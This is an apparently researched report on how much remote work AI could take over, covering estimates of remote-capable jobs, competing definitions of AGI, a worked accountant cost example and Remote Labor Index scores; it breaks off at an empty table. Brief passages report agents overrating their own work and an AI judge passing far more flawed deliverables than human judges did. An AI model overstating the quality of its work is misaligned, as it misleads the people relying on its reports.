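# AI doing the work of remote workers: what would count, what it would do to the economy, and how it compares with the internet and the industrial revolution

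## What is remote work, and how much of the economy is it?

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), remote work means work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, wherever they actually do it. An accountant closing the books at head office does remote work in this sense, and so does a programmer at a kitchen table. A plumber who sends invoices from a phone does remote work only while invoicing, which is a small part of the job. Economists and AI researchers are interested in remote work because AI systems might learn to do nearly all of it while they can still do very little physical work. The effect on output and jobs would depend partly on how much of the economy is remote work, and published estimates for the United States range from 13% of occupations to 46% of wages.

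Matthew Barnett argues in an analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that computer work may be automated before physical work because software has become good at language and vision while general-purpose robots have lagged. Phones already had capable assistants when he wrote, but a robot that could clean an ordinary suburban house still looked years away. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies working from home, made much the same argument at a 2023 webinar, according to Thier (2023), *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming*. Bloom thought call centres, data entry and payroll were at real risk within three to five years, whereas a robot that could take over his classroom teaching would be clunky and weigh some 2,000 pounds. He expected AI to mostly help people who come into the office two or three days a week.

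Remote work doesn't require physical labor, so slow progress in robotics does not hold back its automation, though other obstacles still might.

### Tasks, jobs and productivity

A task is one activity within a job, such as matching a bank statement against a ledger. An occupation is the set of tasks that one kind of worker does. A bookkeeper matches statements, enters invoices, chases customers who pay late, and explains to the owner why cash is short.

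Automation is a machine doing a task in place of a person, as when accounting software imports and matches bank records on its own. Augmentation is a machine helping a person do the task. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) gives the example of a tool that alerts medical staff to a dangerous drug interaction and leaves the decision to them. The same program can do either, depending on how a firm sets it up.

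Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff put in 10 hours and bake 200 loaves, their labour productivity is 20 loaves an hour. Suppose the owner buys a second oven and the same staff bake 300 loaves in the same time. Labour productivity has gone up by half, but a good part of the gain came from the oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither extra labour nor extra capital explains. A bakery that gets more bread out of the same ovens and the same hours, by reordering its shifts, has raised its TFP. For a whole economy, economists usually compute it as a remainder:

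TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose labour earns two thirds of income, output and capital both grow by 3%, and hours grow by 0.6%. TFP growth is then 1.6%, which is the 3% output growth minus 0.4 points for the growth in hours and 1 point for the growth in capital. Because AI runs on costly chips and data centres, replacing office staff with computing power could raise output per hour a lot and TFP much less.

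### How many jobs could people do from home?

Most estimates go back to O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in almost 1,000 occupations and uses surveys to describe what the work is like. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used the survey answers to rule out occupations that people couldn't do entirely at home. They excluded any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions. For instance, they excluded an occupation if its average worker uses email less than once a month or spends most of the time walking or running, or if handling objects, operating vehicles or dealing directly with the public is very important to the job. They counted the remaining occupations as work that people could do entirely at home.

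Dingel and Neiman then matched each occupation with its number of workers and their pay. They found that 37% of US jobs pass the rule. Because those jobs tend to pay well, they account for 46% of all wages, assuming people in every occupation work the same hours. As a check, the two also scored occupations by hand, and agreed with each other in about 85% of cases. The table compares the share of jobs that pass the rule with the share from hand scoring.

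| Occupational group | By rule | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 100% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 85% |
| Legal | 97% | 84% |
| Business and financial operations | 88% | 92% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 51% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% |
| Sales | 28% | 21% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5% | 6% |
| Construction and extraction | 0% | 0% |

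Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound, since their conditions don't exclude jobs that are merely awkward to do at home. The main example is teaching, as the rule counts 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was more reasonable in April 2020 than it is now. Excluding teachers lowers the total by about six percentage points. *How Many People Work From Home?* (Decker, 2026) repeated the exercise using an AI model, Claude, to recode the occupations. Decker got 30% after removing education alone, close to the result of Dingel and Neiman's own subtraction, and 25% after reconsidering every occupation. The 25% depends on Claude's judgment of what employers would tolerate, and Decker reports no check by hand.

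Dingel and Neiman's estimate is also hard to apply to AI, because they asked where a person could work. Their rule gives telephone operators, travel agents and reservation clerks a score of zero, but when the two economists scored occupations by hand, both rated all three as fully doable from home. The difference is probably due to the rule's condition about dealing directly with the public. That condition is the most common reason for excluding an occupation that passes every other test, and occupations that fail on it alone hold almost 9% of US employment. Many of those workers serve people face to face, but some do the kind of telephone work that Bloom put first in line. So 37% may be an upper bound on the share of jobs that people could do from home, but not on the share that software could do.

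Workers' own answers give a similar figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* covers 2024–25. Its *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019) covers 2017–18, before the pandemic. The mix of occupations probably did not change enough in seven years to explain the eight-point rise. Employers' habits and the software for meeting and sharing files did change, and both affect whether workers say they could work at home.

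### Counting tasks instead of jobs

Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI looks at individual tasks. He had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, read the description of each task in O*NET and label whether it could be done remotely or required someone on site. He checked a small random sample and thought the labels were accurate. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and 18% had all of their top three labeled remote.

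That is far below 37%, and the gap surprised him. He thinks the pandemic temporarily lowered the standard for doing a job adequately from home, and that Dingel and Neiman measured against that lower standard. This is surely part of it, but the result also depends on whether we count occupations or tasks. Kindergarten teaching passes the 15 conditions, so the whole job counts toward the 37% and the whole salary toward the 46%. Dingel and Neiman both scored it zero when they rated it by hand. A teacher could plan activities, write to parents and keep records remotely, but has to be in the room to settle quarrels and help children into their coats. A count of tasks would include the teacher's planning, letters and records as remote work. A count of occupations whose top-listed tasks are all remote would leave the teacher out entirely.

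Estimates also differ because they weight occupations differently. Dingel and Neiman count jobs, so an occupation with a million workers matters a thousand times as much as one with a thousand, whereas a share of occupations gives both the same weight.

Barnett's two results suggest that remote tasks are partly concentrated in certain occupations. If the 34% of tasks that are remote were spread at random, only about 0.45% of occupations (0.34 to the fifth power) would have all five of their top tasks remote, but the actual share is 13%. If every occupation listed the same number of tasks, fully remote occupations could account for at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, leaving over 60% of remote tasks in jobs that also need someone present.

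Which number to use depends on the question. The 46% of wages is the pay that goes to people who could, at a stretch, do their whole job from home. The 34% of tasks is a better guide to how far software could reach into the economy, since it includes the paperwork of nurses and site managers. It is not a share of working time, because some tasks take a morning and others five minutes, but Barnett has to assume that the share of tasks equals the share of working time when he puts the 34% into his model of economic growth. The 13% to 18% range is the most relevant to how many occupations an employer could hand over entirely to AI.

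### How much work people actually do from home

All of these are estimates of how much work people could do from home. The most current source on how much they actually do from home is a monthly online survey of US workers aged 20 to 64. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, put the share of paid full days worked from home at about 26% in July 2026. Over the year to August, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their week and 62% worked entirely on site. People with a graduate degree worked about a third of their days from home in 2026, compared with about a fifth for people with a high school education or less.

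Remote work grew slowly for decades and then jumped. Davis, who helps run the same survey, puts it at 0.6% of paid days in 1975, 3.4% in 2005 and 7.2% in 2019. The share passed 50% in spring 2020. It has since settled far above its earlier levels, though it has drifted down slightly in the last few years.

Other surveys give lower figures. In Decker's comparison, the online survey put work from home at 28.7% of days, while the government's time-use survey, which asks people what they did over the previous 24 hours, put it at 19.8%. The Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of the labour force, put it at 14.3% of hours. Decker argues that people who answer online surveys work online more than others do, even others of the same age and level of education. Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that they may over-sample tech-savvy people, especially among the least educated. Decker's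 best evidence is that the online data show about 20% of hotel and restaurant work happening at home, while Dingel and Neiman's generous rule finds that people could do only 4% of jobs in that industry from home.

His further claim, that there cannot be more remote workers than remote jobs, is weaker. Many people whose jobs require them on site some of the time still work from home a day or two a week, and the online survey includes those days in its share. Americans seem to work somewhere between a fifth and a quarter of their days from home. The share of workers who are at home most of the time is smaller, at 12.9% in 2025, up from 5.7% in 2019, according to Census data in Boston 25 News' *Where Americans are still working from home*.

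Days worked at home are a poor measure of remote work as defined above, because much of it happens in offices. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed 1,835 college-educated, full-time American workers in September 2026. On roughly half of their office days, respondents did only solo work or video calls, and 37% had at least one virtual meeting although everyone in it was in the office that day. Emanuel and Harrington estimate that counting only work done at home misses up to three quarters of remote work. Their sample was an online panel of graduates, so the estimate can't be generalized to the whole workforce, and solo work is not always computer work. Even so, if an AI system could do these jobs, the fact that people now commute to them would not be an obstacle.

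### Rich and poor countries

Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, using each country's own mix of occupations. The share of jobs that people could do at home is higher in richer countries. It is above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom and below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries where income per person is under a third of the American level, the share may be only half that of the United States.

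Even the low figures are probably too high for some poor countries, since the method assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere as in America. Dingel and Neiman cite a study by Fernando Saltiel, based on surveys of workers in ten developing economies, that found shares between 5% and 23%. Saltiel's figure for Ghana was roughly 5%, compared with their 14%, and for Laos it was 9%, compared with their 21%.

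Remote workers can be at risk even where remote work is a small share of the national economy. Thier reported that Bloom thought the danger was greater for workers in India, the Philippines and Mexico, because rich countries have already moved so many call-centre and data-entry jobs there.

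## What would count as AI doing the work of remote workers?

An AI system that drafts a remote worker's emails does part of the job but hasn't replaced the worker. Since at least 2005, researchers and company heads have tried to define when AI could be said to have done so, and their definitions differ a good deal. Software that is very good at most computer tasks would meet some of them. Others require machines that could take over jobs across the economy, including roofing. Many people call all of these artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI about as broadly capable as a person. So two people who disagree about how close AGI is may just have different definitions in mind.

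### From the employment test to the drop-in worker

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for machines. The usual yardstick was Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. Under Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people do for pay, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. In his lecture slides, he gave receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer as examples, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks his test as harder than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. That seems right, since a degree doesn't prove that its holder can fix a roof or run a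 conference.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" by the size of its effect, as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), most readers took this to mean something much smaller, partly because people had begun to talk loosely of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

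Karnofsky thought his comparison left too much to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, without human help and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. The second is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off a change on that scale. The third is to be such a technology itself, for instance in surveillance or weapons. AI could therefore be transformative without being able to do an office worker's job.

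OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a shorter definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also makes a promise in the Charter that depends on this definition. If a safety-minded rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. An outsider would probably struggle to show that a rival had reached that point, because the Charter gives no test for AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

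In her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described a "virtual professional", a program that would work at a computer as an educated person does, without needing a robot body. Karnofsky, who summarised the report for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, preferred to consider AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This would include a lot of laboratory work but exclude most bookkeeping.

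The link to remote jobs became explicit in 2023 in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Habryka asked three forecasters when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The forecasters were Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Ege Erdil of Epoch, and Cotra, whose slides supplied the wording. Their median estimates ranged from 4 to 40 years. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo usually had a less demanding endpoint in mind than she did. Giving all three the same question removed most of that difference, though she doubted it removed all of it.

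Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It joins a company like a new employee, reads the internal documents, messages colleagues, uses the same software as everyone else, and works independently for weeks to finish a large project. He thought the models of the time were clever enough for a good share of this work. But they lacked context about the firm, like a new hire five minutes after arriving, could think usefully for only a few minutes at a stretch, and couldn't operate a computer.

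Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set a higher standard of quality in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet as a person working virtually does. It can work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He gave nearly the same description in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote there that such systems might be one to two years away.

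Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, set a much lower bar in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. He concluded that Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, "almost" met this definition. He gave the model a handful of hard tasks and judged the results himself, which is informative but far from a representative sample of computer work.

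### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Share of work covered | Independence | Cost against a human | Ability or actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, employment test (2005) | All paid jobs, including physical ones, scored as a fraction | Implied by doing a whole job | Not stated | Ability |
| Karnofsky, comparison with past revolutions (2016) | No set share | Not stated | Not stated | Effect on the world |
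| Karnofsky, jobs condition (2016) | Tasks behind most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of wages | No human help | About the same | Ability |
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" | Not stated | Ability |
| Habryka, dialogue question (2023) | 99% of fully remote jobs | Implied by replacing workers | Not stated | Ability |
| Aschenbrenner, drop-in remote worker (2024) | All jobs that people could do remotely | Learns the firm's ways like a new hire and works alone for weeks | Not stated | Ability, with use expected to follow quickly |
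| Amodei, powerful AI (2024) | Anything a person can do virtually, better than the best people | Works alone for hours to weeks | Not stated | Ability |
| Mollick, AGI (2026) | Most intellectual tasks done with a computer | Not stated | Not stated | Ability |

The definitions that count physical work are much harder to meet. By Dingel and Neiman's rule, people who could do their whole job from home earn 46% of US wages, and the share of such jobs is lower in poorer countries. An AI system that could do all of those jobs would therefore probably still miss Karnofsky's mark of half the world's wages, and would be far from a full score on Nilsson's test. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on what counts as "economically valuable work". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed four definitions of transformative AI, found all of them somewhat ambiguous,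 and raised the same difficulty about a definition based on "economically useful work".

The table has almost nothing on cost, which is odd for a set of ideas about replacing paid workers. Commenters on the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* noticed the gap. One calculated that if developers reached human-level AI mainly by spending about 300 times more on computing power, running it might cost around $200 an hour. Another replied that developers would split the extra power between a larger model and longer training, and only the larger model would raise the hourly cost, so the figure should be nearer $15. Both calculations are rough and use 2023 prices. But a system that costs $15 an hour would undercut most American office workers, while an equally able one that costs $200 would undercut very few.

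Nobody in the table names a period of independent work longer than a few weeks. Employees stay for years and become more valuable as they learn which customers pay late and which manager needs to see a draft. A system that could replace 99% of remote workers would have to do this too, but the dialogue question only implies it. Mollick's trials show why it should be explicit. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and proposed a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are coming up. He would have been impressed if his MBA students had produced it. But he stopped before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return, so the trial tested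 planning but not months of running a company.

### Ability and actual use

AI systems might be able to do a job for years before employers use them for it. In the comments on the dialogue, Kokotajlo expected AI to become able to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023 first, then 99% of all tasks, including physical ones. He expected the actual automation of all those tasks to come last. Adoption could be delayed because there may not be enough computing power to replace everyone at once, managers don't dismiss whole departments overnight, and clients or regulators may insist on a person.

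Firms may also use AI for work that it does less well than people. A firm might replace its support staff with a worse chatbot if the savings exceeded the cost of the complaints. A count of lost jobs therefore would not show that AI had matched the people who held them.

Aschenbrenner expects the gap to be short for a drop-in worker. Firms need time to rebuild their workflows to get value out of weaker systems. A drop-in worker wouldn't require this, so he thinks it could arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier systems, and the economic gain could come as a sudden jump. His argument depends on the system being as easy to take on as a person. A system that is very good at most of a job but unreliable at the rest would still need a workflow built around it. He also accepts that regulation or social choices could slow the spread of drop-in workers in medicine and law.

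Amodei's essay gives further reasons why even very capable AI might have limited effects at first. Experiments take time, some data don't exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects AI to get around many of these limits eventually.

In 2024, AI's test results and everyday use diverged. One participant in the dialogue, looking back, wrote that AI had improved on coding tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as expected. They had also expected an assistant good enough to book flights and restaurants, but none had appeared.

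### An accountant with ten tasks

Suppose an accountant costs a firm $50 an hour and spends a 40-hour week on ten tasks of four hours each. An AI system does eight of the tasks well, including matching bank records, entering invoices and drafting the monthly accounts. It does poorly at the other two, which are deciding how much of a debt to write off when a customer may not pay and explaining the accounts to the auditor. Suppose also that the same system can do 80% of every other remote job.

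This system meets Mollick's definition if it does the eight tasks as well as most experts, because he only requires most tasks. It fails the 99% test because it can do 80% of the work in remote jobs but can't replace anyone in them. It isn't Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker either, since the firm still needs an accountant, and the job doesn't count toward Nilsson's fraction. Eight tenths of 46% is about 37% of US wages, which is below Karnofsky's threshold, and below OpenAI's if physical work counts. Whether it meets Amodei's definition depends on why it can't do the last two tasks. If it misjudges debts, it isn't good enough. But if the auditor simply refuses to deal with software, it could meet the definition even though the firm still needs an accountant.

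The saving depends mostly on checking:

weekly saving = hours handed over × hourly cost × (1 − share of that time spent checking − share spent redoing) − cost of the AI

If nobody checks the AI's work, the firm saves 32 hours, or $1,600 a week before it pays for the AI. If a person has to check every output and this takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, the saving falls to $1,200. If the checker has to go back to the original invoices and needs three quarters of the time, it falls to $400. If the AI also gets one output in ten wrong and the accountant has to redo it from scratch, that costs another $160 and leaves $240 a week. An AI subscription costing that much would cancel the saving.

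Checking AI's output can easily become the larger part of the work. Mollick spent less than an hour having Fable write an entrepreneurship paper that would have taken a person months. The paper is 182 pages long, and no human has fully checked it. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect people in office work generally to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking while AI carries out the tasks.

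If checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the time the tasks used to take, our accountant has 16 hours of work left each week, 8 on the two remaining tasks and 8 on checking. A department of five accountants would have 80 hours left, enough work for two people if the amount of work stays the same. So a large firm could cut jobs well before AI can do all ten tasks, but it would still need at least one accountant to judge the debts and deal with the auditor. A small firm with a single accountant would keep that accountant on shorter hours or buy those hours from an outside practice.

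The last two tasks also limit how much one person can handle. Even if the AI's output needed no checking, eight hours of human work would remain for each set of books, so an accountant could look after at most five sets. If the AI learned the last two tasks but still needed checking, ten hours a week would remain. The job disappears only when the AI can do all ten tasks and the firm trusts the results. The tasks are also connected, because whoever explains the accounts to the auditor has to know what is in them, and an accountant who no longer enters the invoices has to learn that some other way.

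The firm might also find a way around the two tasks. If it wrote off debts by a fixed rule and let the auditor query the records directly, it might not need the accountant, even if the AI had not improved. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did, so comparing AI with humans skill by skill may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

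### What a usable threshold has to specify

In this report, the remote-work threshold is the point at which AI systems can do the work of remote workers at a competitive cost. The threshold concerns what AI is able to do, and several details have to be settled before anyone could tell whether AI had reached it.

The list of work should be fixed at a date, as Karnofsky fixed his at 2016 and the dialogue at 2023, because jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. An accountant in 2030 may spend most of the week checking software, so a test based on that job would measure something different from one based on the job in 2023. It also matters whether the test counts jobs or tasks. Habryka asked about 99% of jobs, and Kokotajlo later restated the question as 99% of tasks. If every job had 100 tasks and AI failed at one in each, it could do 99% of the tasks but none of the jobs in full.

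The threshold also needs a standard of quality, and the candidates range from acceptable work (Nilsson) through most experts (Mollick) to better than the best people alive (Amodei). Good average performance isn't enough, because an accountant who does excellent work for eleven months and invents a payment in the twelfth is not a good accountant. The threshold must also specify what the AI receives at the start, how long it works alone, and who checks the results. The cost should include checking and setup, which for accounting could come to more than the AI subscription.

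Some of the definitions are easier to test than others. We could judge Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions only in hindsight, and Muehlhauser allows that AI might lock in such a change well before it happens. Amodei's criteria for speed, interfaces and length of tasks are measurable, but there is no agreed way to measure "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". OpenAI's definition would become testable if the company said which work it counts and whether it weighs that work by hours or by wages.

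Mollick's definition is the closest to what existing tests measure, because judges can compare an AI's output on a computer task with an expert's. Brand and Burnham reviewed three such tests and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs. Each test gives the AI a single written request and grades the result. The request doesn't change partway through, and the AI doesn't have to work around company policy or ask a colleague what the client really wanted.

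Testing the dialogue's question would mean placing AI systems in a random sample of remote jobs, alongside newly hired people, and comparing them after several months. The 99% threshold makes this expensive, because a trial would need roughly 300 successes in a row to support the claim with the usual 95% confidence. If AI could replace only 98.9% of remote workers, it would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen jobs without a failure. To support the claim that AI could replace more than half of remote workers, 59 successes in 100 jobs would be enough.

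## How much remote work can AI systems complete today?

A trial that places AI systems in randomly chosen remote jobs would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly test AI on separate pieces of work. The scores depend heavily on which pieces they choose. In February 2026 the best AI systems did at least as well as professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test of office work, but on only 4% of the projects in a test of freelance work. By November the best score on the freelance test had risen to 41%.

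### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standardised test. They hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. A few dozen of these came from other sources, mostly people who had published their work online.

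Each project consists of a brief, the input files, and the work that the professional delivered. In one, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of its emerald-cut one. The input is a picture of the ring with its specifications, and the client expects a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. According to the professionals, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. The whole set cost $143,991.

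To test an AI system, the researchers give it the brief and the files and tell it to finish without asking questions. Three trained judges then compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they commissioned. The judges forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's work has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work passes, meaning the judges consider it at least as good as the professional's.

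The judges agreed with one another in 94.4% of cases, the researchers re-examined every AI success, and a second look at 50 random projects turned up no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. But judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, with a limit of 20. This was enough in 2025 because the AI systems' mistakes were obvious. For example, one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to need more time, and to disagree more often, as AI improved. A wrong measurement in an otherwise professional floor plan is easy to miss in 20 minutes, so recent scores may be a little too high.

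### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the scores up to July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the top five on 10 November. The last column is each rate multiplied by 240.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
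| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5 at first scored slightly higher, at 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Differences this small mean little in a test with 240 projects. Scale Labs publishes no margins of error, but if the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% range for Fable 5.2 would be about 35% to 48%. Its lead over the other systems is much too large to be luck, but Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra by only one project.

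When the index came out, Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. This was a fair reading of a 97.5% failure rate, but it soon became outdated. The few successes in 2025 were mostly sound effects, logos, short reports and interactive charts, and these jobs paid little. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, about $290 each, so it passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI systems are still best at the same kinds of work. They have most trouble with projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

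The Center for AI Safety's July newsletter, *AISN #76*, had already described the scores as an exponential trend. In November the center wrote that the best score was doubling every three months, and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The scores fit that rate, since going from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in a little over a year. But the rate depends on one model. The next best score on the November ranking, 21.3%, would imply a doubling time of about four months. The trend also can't last, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would exceed 100%. The remaining projects are presumably harder than the ones AI has already completed, so progress may slow.

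It is also unclear what 41% of these projects would mean for freelance work as a whole. The researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the index harder than the real market. They also left out work that requires dealing with clients or working in a team, which probably makes the index easier, and most legal work, because of privacy.

### How much of the rise came from a better set-up

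An AI model needs software around it to open files, run programs and save its work. The testers have improved this software since 2025, so the first and last scores in the table come from different test conditions.

At launch, an attempt normally had a time limit of one hour and a budget of up to $30, although half the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. Some projects required 3D or video programs, but the computers the models worked on lacked much of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham thought these restrictions probably led to results that understated what the models could do. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

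The July set-up also had a second AI agent as a critic. It opened the files the first agent had produced, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic had no more objections or the money ran out. The testers added the critic because agents tend to rate their own work too highly and rarely look for faults in it. They report that it improved the results but don't say by how much.

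Improvements to the testing set-up probably explain a few percentage points of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limits and extra software, and it scored only 3.75%, three projects more than Manus. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the July set-up with the critic, and their scores still ranged from 6.25% to 15.8%. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but this was less of an advantage than it seems, because its tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) cost more and the testers chose both budgets so that most projects would finish before reaching the limit.

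From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, successive versions of one model, the score on the same ranking rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Better software can hardly explain that gap. Welingelichte Kringen still describes a 24-hour limit and a fixed budget per project, so unless the testers changed something else for Fable 5.2, most of the increase comes from the model.

Whether a gain comes from the model or from the software around it doesn't matter to an employer, but it matters to anyone extrapolating the trend, because the testers can only go from one hour to 24 hours once.

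### Why the judges are still human

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge inspected both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models was about 3%, close to the human judges' 3.3%, and then used it on two newer models.

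| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's.

For example, the brief for a bathroom redesign asked for a floor plan and realistic images of the new room. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking image, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry to notice this. The testers attribute the problem to AI judges being weak at using such programs, as the AI workers are.

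In the accountant example, checking took up much of the time that AI had freed. Having a second AI do the checking could reduce that time, and the critic agent's results show that a second AI can help improve a piece of work. But the AI judge's results suggest that a firm relying on AI to approve finished work would accept a lot of bad work. Those results cover two models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the newer ones may be better judges.

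### Longer projects were not harder

People often describe an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That seems to hold for programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

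AI still can't do some tasks that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music or testing a game while it runs. But it can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Many of the hours in these projects also go into fiddly details. Brand and Burnham give the example of a 3D model and five short animations for a set of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours.

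So a time horizon of, say, 16 hours doesn't mean that AI could complete most remote work that takes people two days. Fable 5 had passed only 38 projects when the Center did this analysis, too few to detect a weak relationship. The Center also acknowledges that the pattern may change as models improve.

### What an AI attempt costs against a freelancer

In 2025 an AI attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average, while freelancers charged an average of $632.60. Nearly all the AI attempts were worthless, so this roughly 270-fold difference in price overstates the savings. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much the cost of all 240 projects would fall if a client used the cheapest method that worked for each one. This is a better measure, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, so a client could save that much only by knowing in advance which projects the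 AI would get right.

A more realistic client lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough:

expected cost = AI attempt + checking + (1 − automation rate) × freelancer's price

Trying the AI first saves money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than the automation rate times the freelancer's price. The table shows that limit.

| Automation rate | $200 project (the median) | $632.60 project (the mean) |
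|---|---|---|
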